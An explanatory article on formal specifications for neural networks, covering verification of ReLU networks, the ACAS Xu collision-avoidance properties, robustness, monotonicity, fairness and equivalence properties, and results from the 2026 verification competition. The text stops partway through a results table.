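# Formal specifications for neural networks: what can be stated, and how the statements are used to verify and retrain

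## What it means to specify a neural network formally

A formal specification states what a program must do in a logical or mathematical language whose rules of meaning are exact, so the statement is either true or false of any given program. Chip designers use formal specifications routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes. They give the specification to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the design meets it. A neural network is also a program, though it is trained on examples rather than written by hand. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have worked out which requirements on neural networks, and on the machines that contain them, can be stated formally.

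People have been proving programs correct since at least 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine always finishes and returns the factorial of its input. The factorial has a complete mathematical definition, but nobody has one for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, and people train networks for those tasks precisely because the definition is missing. They can often still write down a single requirement, called a property, that any acceptable network should meet. A specification consists of one or more properties. It differs from the natural-language documents that AI companies call specs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior", but that document is English prose written mainly for human readers, and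 no rule of logic settles whether a given model satisfies it.

### Networks, losses and gradient descent

Mathematically, a network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. A very small one might multiply its input x by 2, add 1, and replace the result with zero if it is negative:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The last step is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The 2 and the 1 are the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes.

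Larger networks repeat this pattern in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU or a similar function. Without this function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With enough ReLUs, a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit enters the network as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A network that sorts pictures into classes has one output for each class, and its answer is the class with the largest output.

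Training means choosing the weights. The developer collects m examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and picks a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. Counting mistakes would be the obvious choice, but a small change in the weights usually leaves the count where it was, so the count gives no hint of which way to move them. Developers therefore use smoother measures, such as the mean squared error:

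loss = (1/m) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent then lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose the small network above should return 2 for the input 1. It returns 3, so the squared error is 1. The gradient is 2 for each of the two weights. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from 2 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.8, the output falls to 2.6, and the squared error falls to 0.36. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples because computing the gradient over the whole collection is slow.

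### From a finite test set to every input

Training uses only a finite collection of examples. Developers check the trained network on a test set of examples they held back, but that set is also finite. A specification applies to all inputs of some kind.

The small network, with its original weights, shows the difference between testing a property and proving it. One possible property is that the output is at most 2.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gets 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so every test passes. But the property is false, because the input 0.8 gives 2.6. An input like this, which satisfies the condition on inputs but violates the condition on outputs, is a counterexample. With a limit of 3 instead, the property is true. For x between 0 and 1, the quantity 2x + 1 is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. It also increases with x, so its largest value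 is 3, at x = 1. This argument proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

Verifiers for real networks answer questions of the same form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual problem as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where P is the precondition, the condition assumed of the inputs, and Q is the postcondition, the condition then required of the outputs. The verifier looks for an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q, or else establishes that no such x exists. The same paper argues that networks cannot learn some desirable properties from data alone. Its example is local robustness, the requirement that the output barely change for any input close to a given one, and nearly all of those nearby inputs are absent from the data. A network might still satisfy the property by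 luck. The examples do not force it to, and a good test score does not reveal whether it does.

A partial requirement such as "at most 2.5" rules out certain failures, but a useless network that returns 0 for every input also satisfies it. Developers therefore still use test sets to measure how often a network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.

### System, environment and specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) takes the general form of the verification problem from circuits and software and applies it to AI. A verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property that the system must have, Φ. The verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. It normally supplies a counterexample if S fails, and some verifiers also supply a proof that others can check if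 S succeeds.

The answer depends on all three. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake 40 metres from a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 5 metres short of it. On a dry road, where it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres and stops 15 metres short of the obstacle. On ice, where it can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres and hits the obstacle. The car and the requirement are the same in both cases, but a verifier can correctly report that the system is safe if E contains only dry roads.

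The formula with P and Q is a special case in which S is the network, E only guarantees that inputs satisfy P, and Φ is the postcondition Q. A counterexample is then a single input. When the system acts on its surroundings over time, a counterexample is a whole run, which engineers also call an error trace. It consists of a starting situation and a sequence of inputs that together lead to a violation.

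For complicated systems, a third outcome is common: no answer. Seshia and colleagues expect that in general no algorithm can decide such questions for AI-based systems, even for yes-or-no requirements. Engineers then often settle for falsification, which means searching simulated runs for one that violates Φ. Finding one shows that the system is faulty, at least as modelled, but finding none doesn't prove it safe, because the search may have stopped too early.

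### Four uses of a network

Which requirements are useful depends on where the network sits inside the system S. A network property constrains only the network's inputs and outputs, while a system property, such as "the car stays on the road", constrains the whole system that contains the network. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 Berkeley survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes four typical arrangements.

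In one kind of system, the network handles only perception. It turns camera images into statements such as "there is a car ahead", and a controller acts on them. The vehicle then moves, and the camera captures a new scene. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions affect its next inputs. The network is one part of a larger machine, which usually already has its own requirements.

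Another arrangement keeps the control loop but has the network do everything from processing sensor data to steering, as in an experimental self-driving system from the chipmaker Nvidia. The requirement that matters still concerns the vehicle and the road, but there is no longer an intermediate signal, such as the detected obstacle, for which the engineer could write a separate requirement.

A network that approves or rejects loan applications makes one-off decisions, in that its verdict on one application does not determine the next application it receives. In this case the network is the whole system being designed, so the properties of the network and the properties of the system are the same. A specification can therefore directly require, for example, that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection when everything else on the form stays the same.

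Finally, people have trained networks to do the work of ordinary programs, such as sorting a list. This is the rare case where we can write a complete specification. For sorting, the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input, which determines the correct answer for every list.

The survey acknowledges that the four do not cover the whole field. They leave out networks with internal memory and networks that learn by trial and error while they act.

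### The emergency brake

The survey's main example of the first arrangement is an automatic emergency braking system that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, had modelled and tested. A camera films the road, and an image classifier decides whether there is an obstacle. The controller uses the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to regulate acceleration and braking. In the original example the requirement is that the distance to the obstacle always exceed 5 metres. The survey writes a variant as a formula:

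G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and the object, Δ is the minimum safe distance, and G means "at every moment". G belongs to temporal logic, a family of languages for statements about time. If a pedestrian walks up to a car that has already stopped, the original wording is violated but the survey's wording is not, because of its condition "AV moving". Even a one-line requirement involves such decisions, but an engineer can see and argue about them.

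A requirement on the classifier, by contrast, would have to state in terms of pixels which pictures show an obstacle. For colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible inputs, a number more than four million digits long, and no one has a definition of "car" that sorts them. The braking formula avoids this difficulty because it does not mention the network's inputs or outputs, as Seshia (2021) notes in the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. It uses distances and speeds, which engineers already know how to define.

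A system property also makes it possible to sort the network's mistakes by their consequences. Dreossi and colleagues first analysed the braking system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. A mistake by the real classifier could matter only in situations that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second. The method generates pictures of those situations. In their illustration, the pictures vary a car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness of the scene. The correct label is known without a definition of a car, because the car was placed in the picture when it was generated. When the real classifier gets a picture wrong, a simulation of the complete system checks whether the error leads to a violation. Seshia's slides show two errors from this work by Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, that would count equally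 in a tally of wrong labels, although only one was a real hazard for the braking system.

Even with a requirement for the whole system, engineers usually need a statement about the network itself. Large systems are usually too complex to verify in one piece, so engineers prove something about each part and combine the results. The braking formula does not provide the statement they need about the network. According to the 2018 survey, the constraints it derives from system requirements indicate where to search for counterexamples but do not amount to a specification of the network. Dreossi and colleagues likewise do not expect to prove such systems correct. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry believe more broadly that the system's requirement is easier to write in many if not most cases, and they illustrate this with driving. Their belief is plausible for engineered machines whose purpose can be expressed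 in physical quantities. It helps much less with the loan network, which is not part of a larger machine that could provide a requirement.

### What the 2018 survey contributed

When the survey appeared, work on verifying networks was growing quickly, but the survey found surprisingly little writing on which properties to check. It collected properties that other papers had used, often without stating them as specifications, and classified them in two ways. The first is by meaning, under headings that include robustness, fairness, and assumptions about where the inputs come from. A property can fall under more than one heading. The second is by how much evidence is needed to show a violation. A single run of the braking system can show that it came too close to an obstacle, but showing that the loan network violates its income requirement requires comparing two applications.

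Even with a classification of properties, it is difficult for an engineer to choose which ones a particular product needs. Albarghouthi reports that verification researchers commonly consider specifying properties harder than verifying them, and agrees.

The survey also observes, in one sentence of its conclusion, that formal specifications can be used to retrain networks as well as to verify and test them. Developers can retrain a network on the counterexamples that a verifier finds, or they can build the specification into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss often includes a regularizer, a term that penalises needlessly complicated networks, and the survey suggests extending this term to reflect the specification too. It presents this as a direction for research and reports no experiment of its own. Prototypes have followed, but in 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues still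 described training and verification as two parallel pipelines without a common language, and pointed to published cases where the training objective did not match the property that the verifier checked.

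## Constraints on inputs and outputs

A slightly more general version of the formula with P and Q is

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

where the postcondition Q may mention the input x as well as the output f(x). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a case that needs both. A network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway must return a value within a fixed margin of a linear formula in the network's own inputs. Usually P and Q are simpler: P gives a range for each input, and Q is a handful of linear inequalities on the outputs.

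Unlike the complete specification for sorting, nearly all the specifications below are partial: they narrow the output down without determining it.

A verifier searches for an x that makes P true and Q false, because only such an x makes "P implies Q" false.

Verifiers' answers can confuse newcomers because "sat" (satisfiable) means that the search found a counterexample, so the property is false, while "unsat" means that the property is true. Notation also varies. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as finding an input for which P and Q both hold, so Q has to describe the bad outputs.

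### A network with two inputs

Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Property A is y ≥ 0, and property B is y ≤ 1.5. Both are partial. A complete specification of this network would be y = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂).

The method that needs the least computation to check both properties is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the two terms lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The smallest result these ranges allow is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so −1 ≤ y ≤ 2, which settles neither property. The lower bound is too low because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same inputs. To reach −1, the first term would have to be 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and the second would have to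 be 1, which happens only at (1, 0).

Splitting into cases proves property A. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU never changes anything. The second ReLU has two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is again at least 0.

Cutting the input square into smaller squares works less well here, because interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −h for a square of side h with a corner at (0, 0). With enough squares we can prove y ≥ −0.001, but we can never prove y ≥ 0.

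Property B is false. The first case gives y = 2x₂, which is largest when x₂ = 1, where x₁ must also be 1. At (1, 1) the output is ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2. Running the network once on this input confirms the counterexample.

### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside the computed bounds, so a proof based on them is valid. It is also incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a true property, as it did with A. A complete method always reaches the right verdict eventually. The developers of the verifier PyRAT describe it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), but the time needed can be very long.

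Incomplete methods can still solve many instances. For the 2026 competition, one of the organisers entered a deliberately minimal verifier called SuperSimple. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries a refined bound calculation, and stops without an answer if neither succeeds. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, a little under half.

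Going further requires considering the two cases of each ReLU separately. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of that work by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then corrects the mismatch, and splits into cases only after correcting the same ReLU five times. It also tightens the bounds on every quantity as it runs, which often shows that only one case of a ReLU is possible, as with x₁ + x₂ above. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split.

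The problem remains hard in the worst case, and Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, and finding one would give efficient methods for every problem in NP.

The argument works by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or c" and the letters stand for variables or their negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs is the number of satisfied clauses, so a verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches the total number of clauses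 can solve the puzzle.

But network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. The original proof added a piece of network to exclude such values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that this piece doesn't work, though the theorem still holds once the proof is repaired. The piece accepts 0.5, for example, and when every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, so every puzzle would come out solvable. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also closed a gap in the other half of the proof by showing that if a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to check quickly.

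Simplifying the network doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. Capping the number of ReLUs at a fixed value does help, because it also caps the number of cases. These are worst-case results, and the problem is often much easier for real networks.

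### The ACAS Xu networks

The real networks in the Reluplex experiments came from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had concentrated on a lookup table that turned sensor measurements into advice, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The experimental version replaced it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

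Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Two more quantities, the previous advisory and τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation), determine which network the system uses. There are five possible previous advisories, and the designers chose nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds, which gives 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers and five outputs, which are scores for the five advisories: clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory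 with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tested each on the networks it was meant for:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear-of-conflict scores at most 1500 | 45 | true for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear-of-conflict does not have the highest (worst) score | 36 | true for 1, false for 35 |
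| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear-of-conflict | 42 | true for all |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not clear-of-conflict | 42 | true for all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | true |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear-of-conflict | 1 | true |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear-of-conflict or weak left | 1 | false |
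| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | true |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previously strong left: clear-of-conflict | 1 | true |

Written out in full, property 3 is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for clear-of-conflict is not the lowest

The intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining distance in less than a second. The property rules out a gross error, but it doesn't specify which way to turn, and it covers only a small part of possible encounters.

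Property 2 is

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60
⇒ the score for clear-of-conflict is not the highest

Property 2 requires that "no turn needed" never be the worst advice when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and barely moving. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks. On reflection, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory and property 2 covers only networks whose previous advisory was a turn. The specification was at fault, although it had seemed obviously right. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network. A verifier establishes only that a network and a specification disagree, so somebody who understands the application has to decide which of them to change.

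Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 41 proofs of property 1 took more than four days of computing in total. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled every ACAS Xu instance with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report 186 instances, including 15 combinations of network and property that the original study left out, because the competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. The three verifiers found 47 violations, compared with 36 in 2017. The original study left only five combinations unanswered, so at least six of the 11 new violations come from the added combinations. Those six don't necessarily indicate faults, because those networks were not originally required to satisfy the properties they violate.

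None of the ten properties says that aircraft following the advice will miss each other, since that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

### Local robustness and its variants

Writing the ACAS Xu properties took knowledge of aviation. Local robustness needs far less knowledge of the application, which is one reason it is so common for image classifiers. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ in which no single number differs from the corresponding number in x by more than δ. The set of such x′ is a norm ball, which under this measure of distance is a box centred on x. They tried five values of δ at each of five points on one ACAS Xu network. Three points passed at every value up to 0.1. The other two failed at 0.05 and passed at 0.025. So a single network can be robust at one input and fragile at another, and a result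 for one input doesn't carry over. (Global robustness compares all pairs of nearby inputs, and is much harder to prove.)

Papers on training robust networks use the word "robustness" for several different requirements, often without saying which. Casadio and colleagues separated four of them. Each one has to hold for every x within distance ε of a given input x̂:

- Classification robustness: the correct class gets the highest score in f(x).
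- Standard robustness: the output changes by at most a fixed amount, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class stays above a threshold η.

Even classification robustness, the first of these, differs from the definition of robustness in *Reluplex*. A network that classifies a picture of a 7 as a 9, however we perturb the picture, is robust in the *Reluplex* sense but violates classification robustness.

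Some of the variants imply others. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, since the input moves by at most ε. If the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because no other class can score higher. The second implication can fail when η is below 0.5. At η = 0.4, for example, the correct class could score 0.45 while another scores 0.5.

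Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a badly written digit that a network labels 7 with only 51% confidence. Suppose standard robustness allows the confidence to change by at most 10 percentage points. If a small perturbation raises the confidence to 91%, classification robustness holds because the label is still 7, but standard robustness fails because the confidence has changed by 40 points. If another perturbation lowers the confidence to 49% and changes the label to 9, classification robustness fails even though the confidence has changed by only 2 points.

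Casadio and colleagues think the standard robustness verdict is right in both cases, and they advise against the two classification variants where possible. I expect many engineers to disagree when the rest of the system uses only the label, because a jump in confidence then affects what the system does only if the label changes too.

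## Properties that compare several inputs

Only a pair of decisions can violate the earlier rule that a higher income must never hurt a loan application. For example, a network violates it by rejecting an applicant who earns $40,000 and approving an otherwise identical applicant who earns $35,000.

A trace is the record of one execution. For a network without internal memory, it consists of the input and everything the network computes from it. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. The ACAS Xu properties are trace properties, and so is local robustness, because it compares other inputs with a single fixed one. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies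 it if the system's own set of traces is a member.

The loan rule is a two-safety hyperproperty, which means that two executions are enough to show any violation. Some other hyperproperties require more. For example, a rule of diminishing returns might require the output at the midpoint of two inputs to be at least the average of the outputs at those inputs, so showing a violation takes three executions.

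### Two copies side by side

Most verifiers check only properties of a single run. The standard way around this is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′))

A two-safety property of f is then an ordinary property of F. The precondition is the assumed relation between the two inputs, the postcondition is the required relation between their outputs, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

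Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1, and require that y never fall when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same:

x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′ ⇒ y ≤ y′

Interval arithmetic puts each output between −1 and 2, so it allows y′ − y to be anything from −3 to 3. A proof has to consider the two copies of the network together. Let d = x₁′ − x₁. The input to the first ReLU is never negative, so the first term rises by exactly d. The input to the second ReLU also rises by d, and a ReLU's output never rises by more than its input, so the second term rises by at most d. The first term minus the second therefore cannot fall.

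Adding the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, from 300 to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, which in the worst case squares the number of combinations a verifier may have to check. Until 2026, the usual specification format could describe only one network, so engineers merged the copies into a single file by hand. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the file it checks is no longer the file that runs in the product. Their new version of the format lets users declare that two networks are the same.

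### Why plain global robustness fails

Global robustness extends local robustness to every input:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

No useful classifier satisfies this property on a connected input space, meaning one where we can get from any input to any other in steps as small as we like. Suppose the network approves applicant a and rejects applicant b. If we move from a to b in steps no longer than ε, the label starts as "approve" and ends as "reject", so it must change during some step. The inputs at the two ends of that step are a counterexample. The argument holds for every positive ε and every method of training, unless the network gives all inputs the same label.

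The problem arises because labels change abruptly, whereas numerical outputs can change gradually. For f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), inputs within ε of each other always give outputs within 2ε, so a network can satisfy a global limit on how fast its output changes.

Categories such as "employed" and "retired" also break the walk, since no small steps lead from one to the other. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) reviews two earlier methods that use this fact. They divide the input space by its categorical features and compare inputs only within each part. But a part that still contains a continuous feature, such as income, has the same problem, so changing that feature alone must never change the label.

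### Robustness only where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues instead exempt inputs about which the network is unsure. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The largest probability is the network's confidence. The repaired property is

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

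where κ is a threshold chosen by the user. If a network approves loans from an income of $30,000 upwards and ε is $1,000, its confidence must be no higher than κ for everyone between $29,000 and $31,000.

Verifiers built for ReLUs cannot handle a softmax exactly, so the method replaces it with a piecewise-linear approximation and passes two copies of the resulting network to Marabou, a verifier that works like Reluplex. A proof about the approximation carries over to the real network when the threshold is above one half, but a counterexample may not. The approximation error is negligible with two classes, but it can reach about 0.17 with three and grows with the number of classes. The method is therefore limited to networks with two to five classes.

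The experiments used four networks with at most 50 neurons each, trained on public data about credit risk, income, bar exams and reoffending. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large distances between inputs. It proved the other three robust at all tested thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query.

The proofs behind those three results are valid, but their success may be largely due to networks that rarely change their answer. With two classes, as in the income and bar exam networks, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts only near-ties. The repaired property is then almost the same as the plain one, which a network can satisfy by giving everyone the same answer. About three quarters of the people in the income data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that always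 gave that answer would be right about 75% of the time. The tested network was right 77% of the time.

The repaired property guarantees nothing for low-confidence inputs, and whether a network satisfies it depends on how the network scales its scores. Dividing the final scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged, but lowers a two-class confidence of 0.88 to 0.55. With κ at 0.75, a network that had many violations could pass after this change because its confidence never exceeded κ. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks pass vacuously, and reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. That is fair, but a proof of this kind is worth little without a separate check that the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

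*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts the definition to networks made of logic gates, whose inputs are strings of bits. It checks the property with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true. The boundary problem remains even though the inputs are discrete, because if the tolerance is at least one step on a numerical scale, a series of changes within the tolerance can still lead from one label to another.

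### Monotonicity and invariance

The loan rule is an example of monotonicity:

for all x, x′: x ≼ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x ≼ x′ means that applicant x′ earns at least as much as applicant x and is otherwise identical. Approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Useful classifiers can satisfy this property, such as one that approves everyone above a fixed income.

"Otherwise identical" is hard to define when one input depends on another. Suppose the form also contains the ratio of debt to income. Two applicants with a ratio of 30% and incomes of $40,000 and $80,000 owe $12,000 and $24,000, so they differ in debt as well as income. If they owed the same amount, their ratios would differ. Comparing applicants with the same ratio therefore gives a different property from comparing applicants with the same debt, and a lender might want only one of the two.

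Monotonicity also has a local version. Ladner and colleagues describe networks in the 2026 verification competition that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the specifications for these networks cover shifts of 5% to 20% from one recorded input. Because that input is fixed, checking them requires only one copy of the network.

Other properties require two outputs to be equal. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines permutation invariance as the requirement that reordering the inputs never changes the output. A network that reads a list of ten past loans might need this property. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a verifier has to check only the nine swaps of neighbouring items, because repeated swaps produce every order.

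### Fairness between individuals

Individual fairness requires a network to treat similar people similarly. A common version divides each input into a sensitive attribute s, such as gender, and the remaining attributes n:

for all x, x′: s ≠ s′ and ‖n − n′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

If ε is zero, the two people differ only in the sensitive attribute. If ε is larger, the boundary problem recurs, and even a network that ignores gender fails. For example, it might approve a man who earns $30,001 and reject a woman who earns $29,999. Athavale and colleagues therefore add the same confidence condition as for robustness.

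They proved the credit network fair for gender and for age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, in about ten seconds each. The results were much worse for the reoffending network, which they had trained themselves on data about COMPAS, a commercial program that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. They found counterexamples for gender at all confidence values. For ethnicity, they found a pair of defendants who received different predictions although the network's confidence in one of the predictions was 0.969. They could prove fairness for ethnicity only above 0.999, which took almost three hours, and a guarantee limited to such high confidence may apply to very few defendants. Between 0.969 and 0.999, the approximation of the softmax was too coarse to determine whether fairness held.

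When ε is zero, a network can easily pass by removing the sensitive attribute from its inputs. It can still discriminate if a remaining attribute, such as a postcode, reveals much the same information. Counterfactual fairness, which Seshia and colleagues list as a separate notion, addresses this by comparing the actual decision with the decision the person would have received if their sensitive attribute had been different. Their postcode might then have been different too, so the comparison requires a causal model that determines what else changes, and the result depends on that model.

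### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a network to approve the same proportion of each group:

Pr[f(x) = approve | s = a] = Pr[f(x) = approve | s = b]

This property is a statement about probabilities, so no pair or longer finite list of applicants can violate it. Sampling can estimate those probabilities, with some margin of error, but it cannot produce a counterexample in the sense used so far.

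Whether a network satisfies demographic parity depends on the distribution of inputs, so the specification is true or false only once that distribution is stated. For example, a network that approves everyone who earns at least $30,000, regardless of group, violates demographic parity in a town where 60% of group a and 40% of group b earn that much, but satisfies it in a town where half of each group does.

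This network satisfies individual fairness in both towns, at least when ε is zero. Conversely, a network that approves everyone above the median income of their own group approves half of each group, but if an income lies between the two medians, it treats people with that income differently depending on their group. An engineer told to make a network "fair" therefore has to find out which requirement is meant.

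### Equivalence of two networks

Developers often replace a network with a smaller or retrained one and want to know whether the new network behaves like the old one. For networks f and g, the usual requirement is

for all x: P(x) ⇒ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ

An equivalence property compares two networks, f and g, on the same input. The side-by-side construction still works, with g replacing the second copy of f. Suppose compression changes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) into g(x) = max(0, 1.9x + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the outputs differ by at most 0.1. For x up to 100, they differ by as much as 10, so a claim of equivalence means little unless it gives the input range. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish local equivalence, near given data, from global equivalence.

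Equivalence is harder to specify for classifiers. If the original network changes its label at x = 0.5 and the compressed one at x = 0.501, they disagree on every input between those points. Requiring identical labels everywhere would rule out almost any compression that moves a boundary even slightly.

Retraining complicates equivalence further because the developer usually wants some behaviour to change. For the ACAS Xu network that violated property 8, full equivalence with the old network would preserve the error. A better specification requires the new behaviour in the region under repair and equivalence elsewhere, with a margin between the two regions because the output of a ReLU network cannot change abruptly at a boundary.

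### What verifiers could check in 2026

The 2026 competition had two new benchmarks of this type, both based on ACAS Xu. Each had 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of either benchmark from its proposers, so the exact properties are unclear.

On the monotonicity benchmark, four verifiers found counterexamples for all 50 instances, and a fifth found them for 47. These results are little evidence of how well verifiers can prove monotonicity, since the property was false in every instance. They also don't show that the networks are faulty. The networks weren't trained to be monotonic, and a violated requirement may itself be wrong, as property 2 showed.

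The other benchmark is called "isomorphic", the term that Roy and colleagues use for networks with the same structure but different weights, as after retraining or after rounding the weights to save memory. Here there was plenty to prove:

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 |
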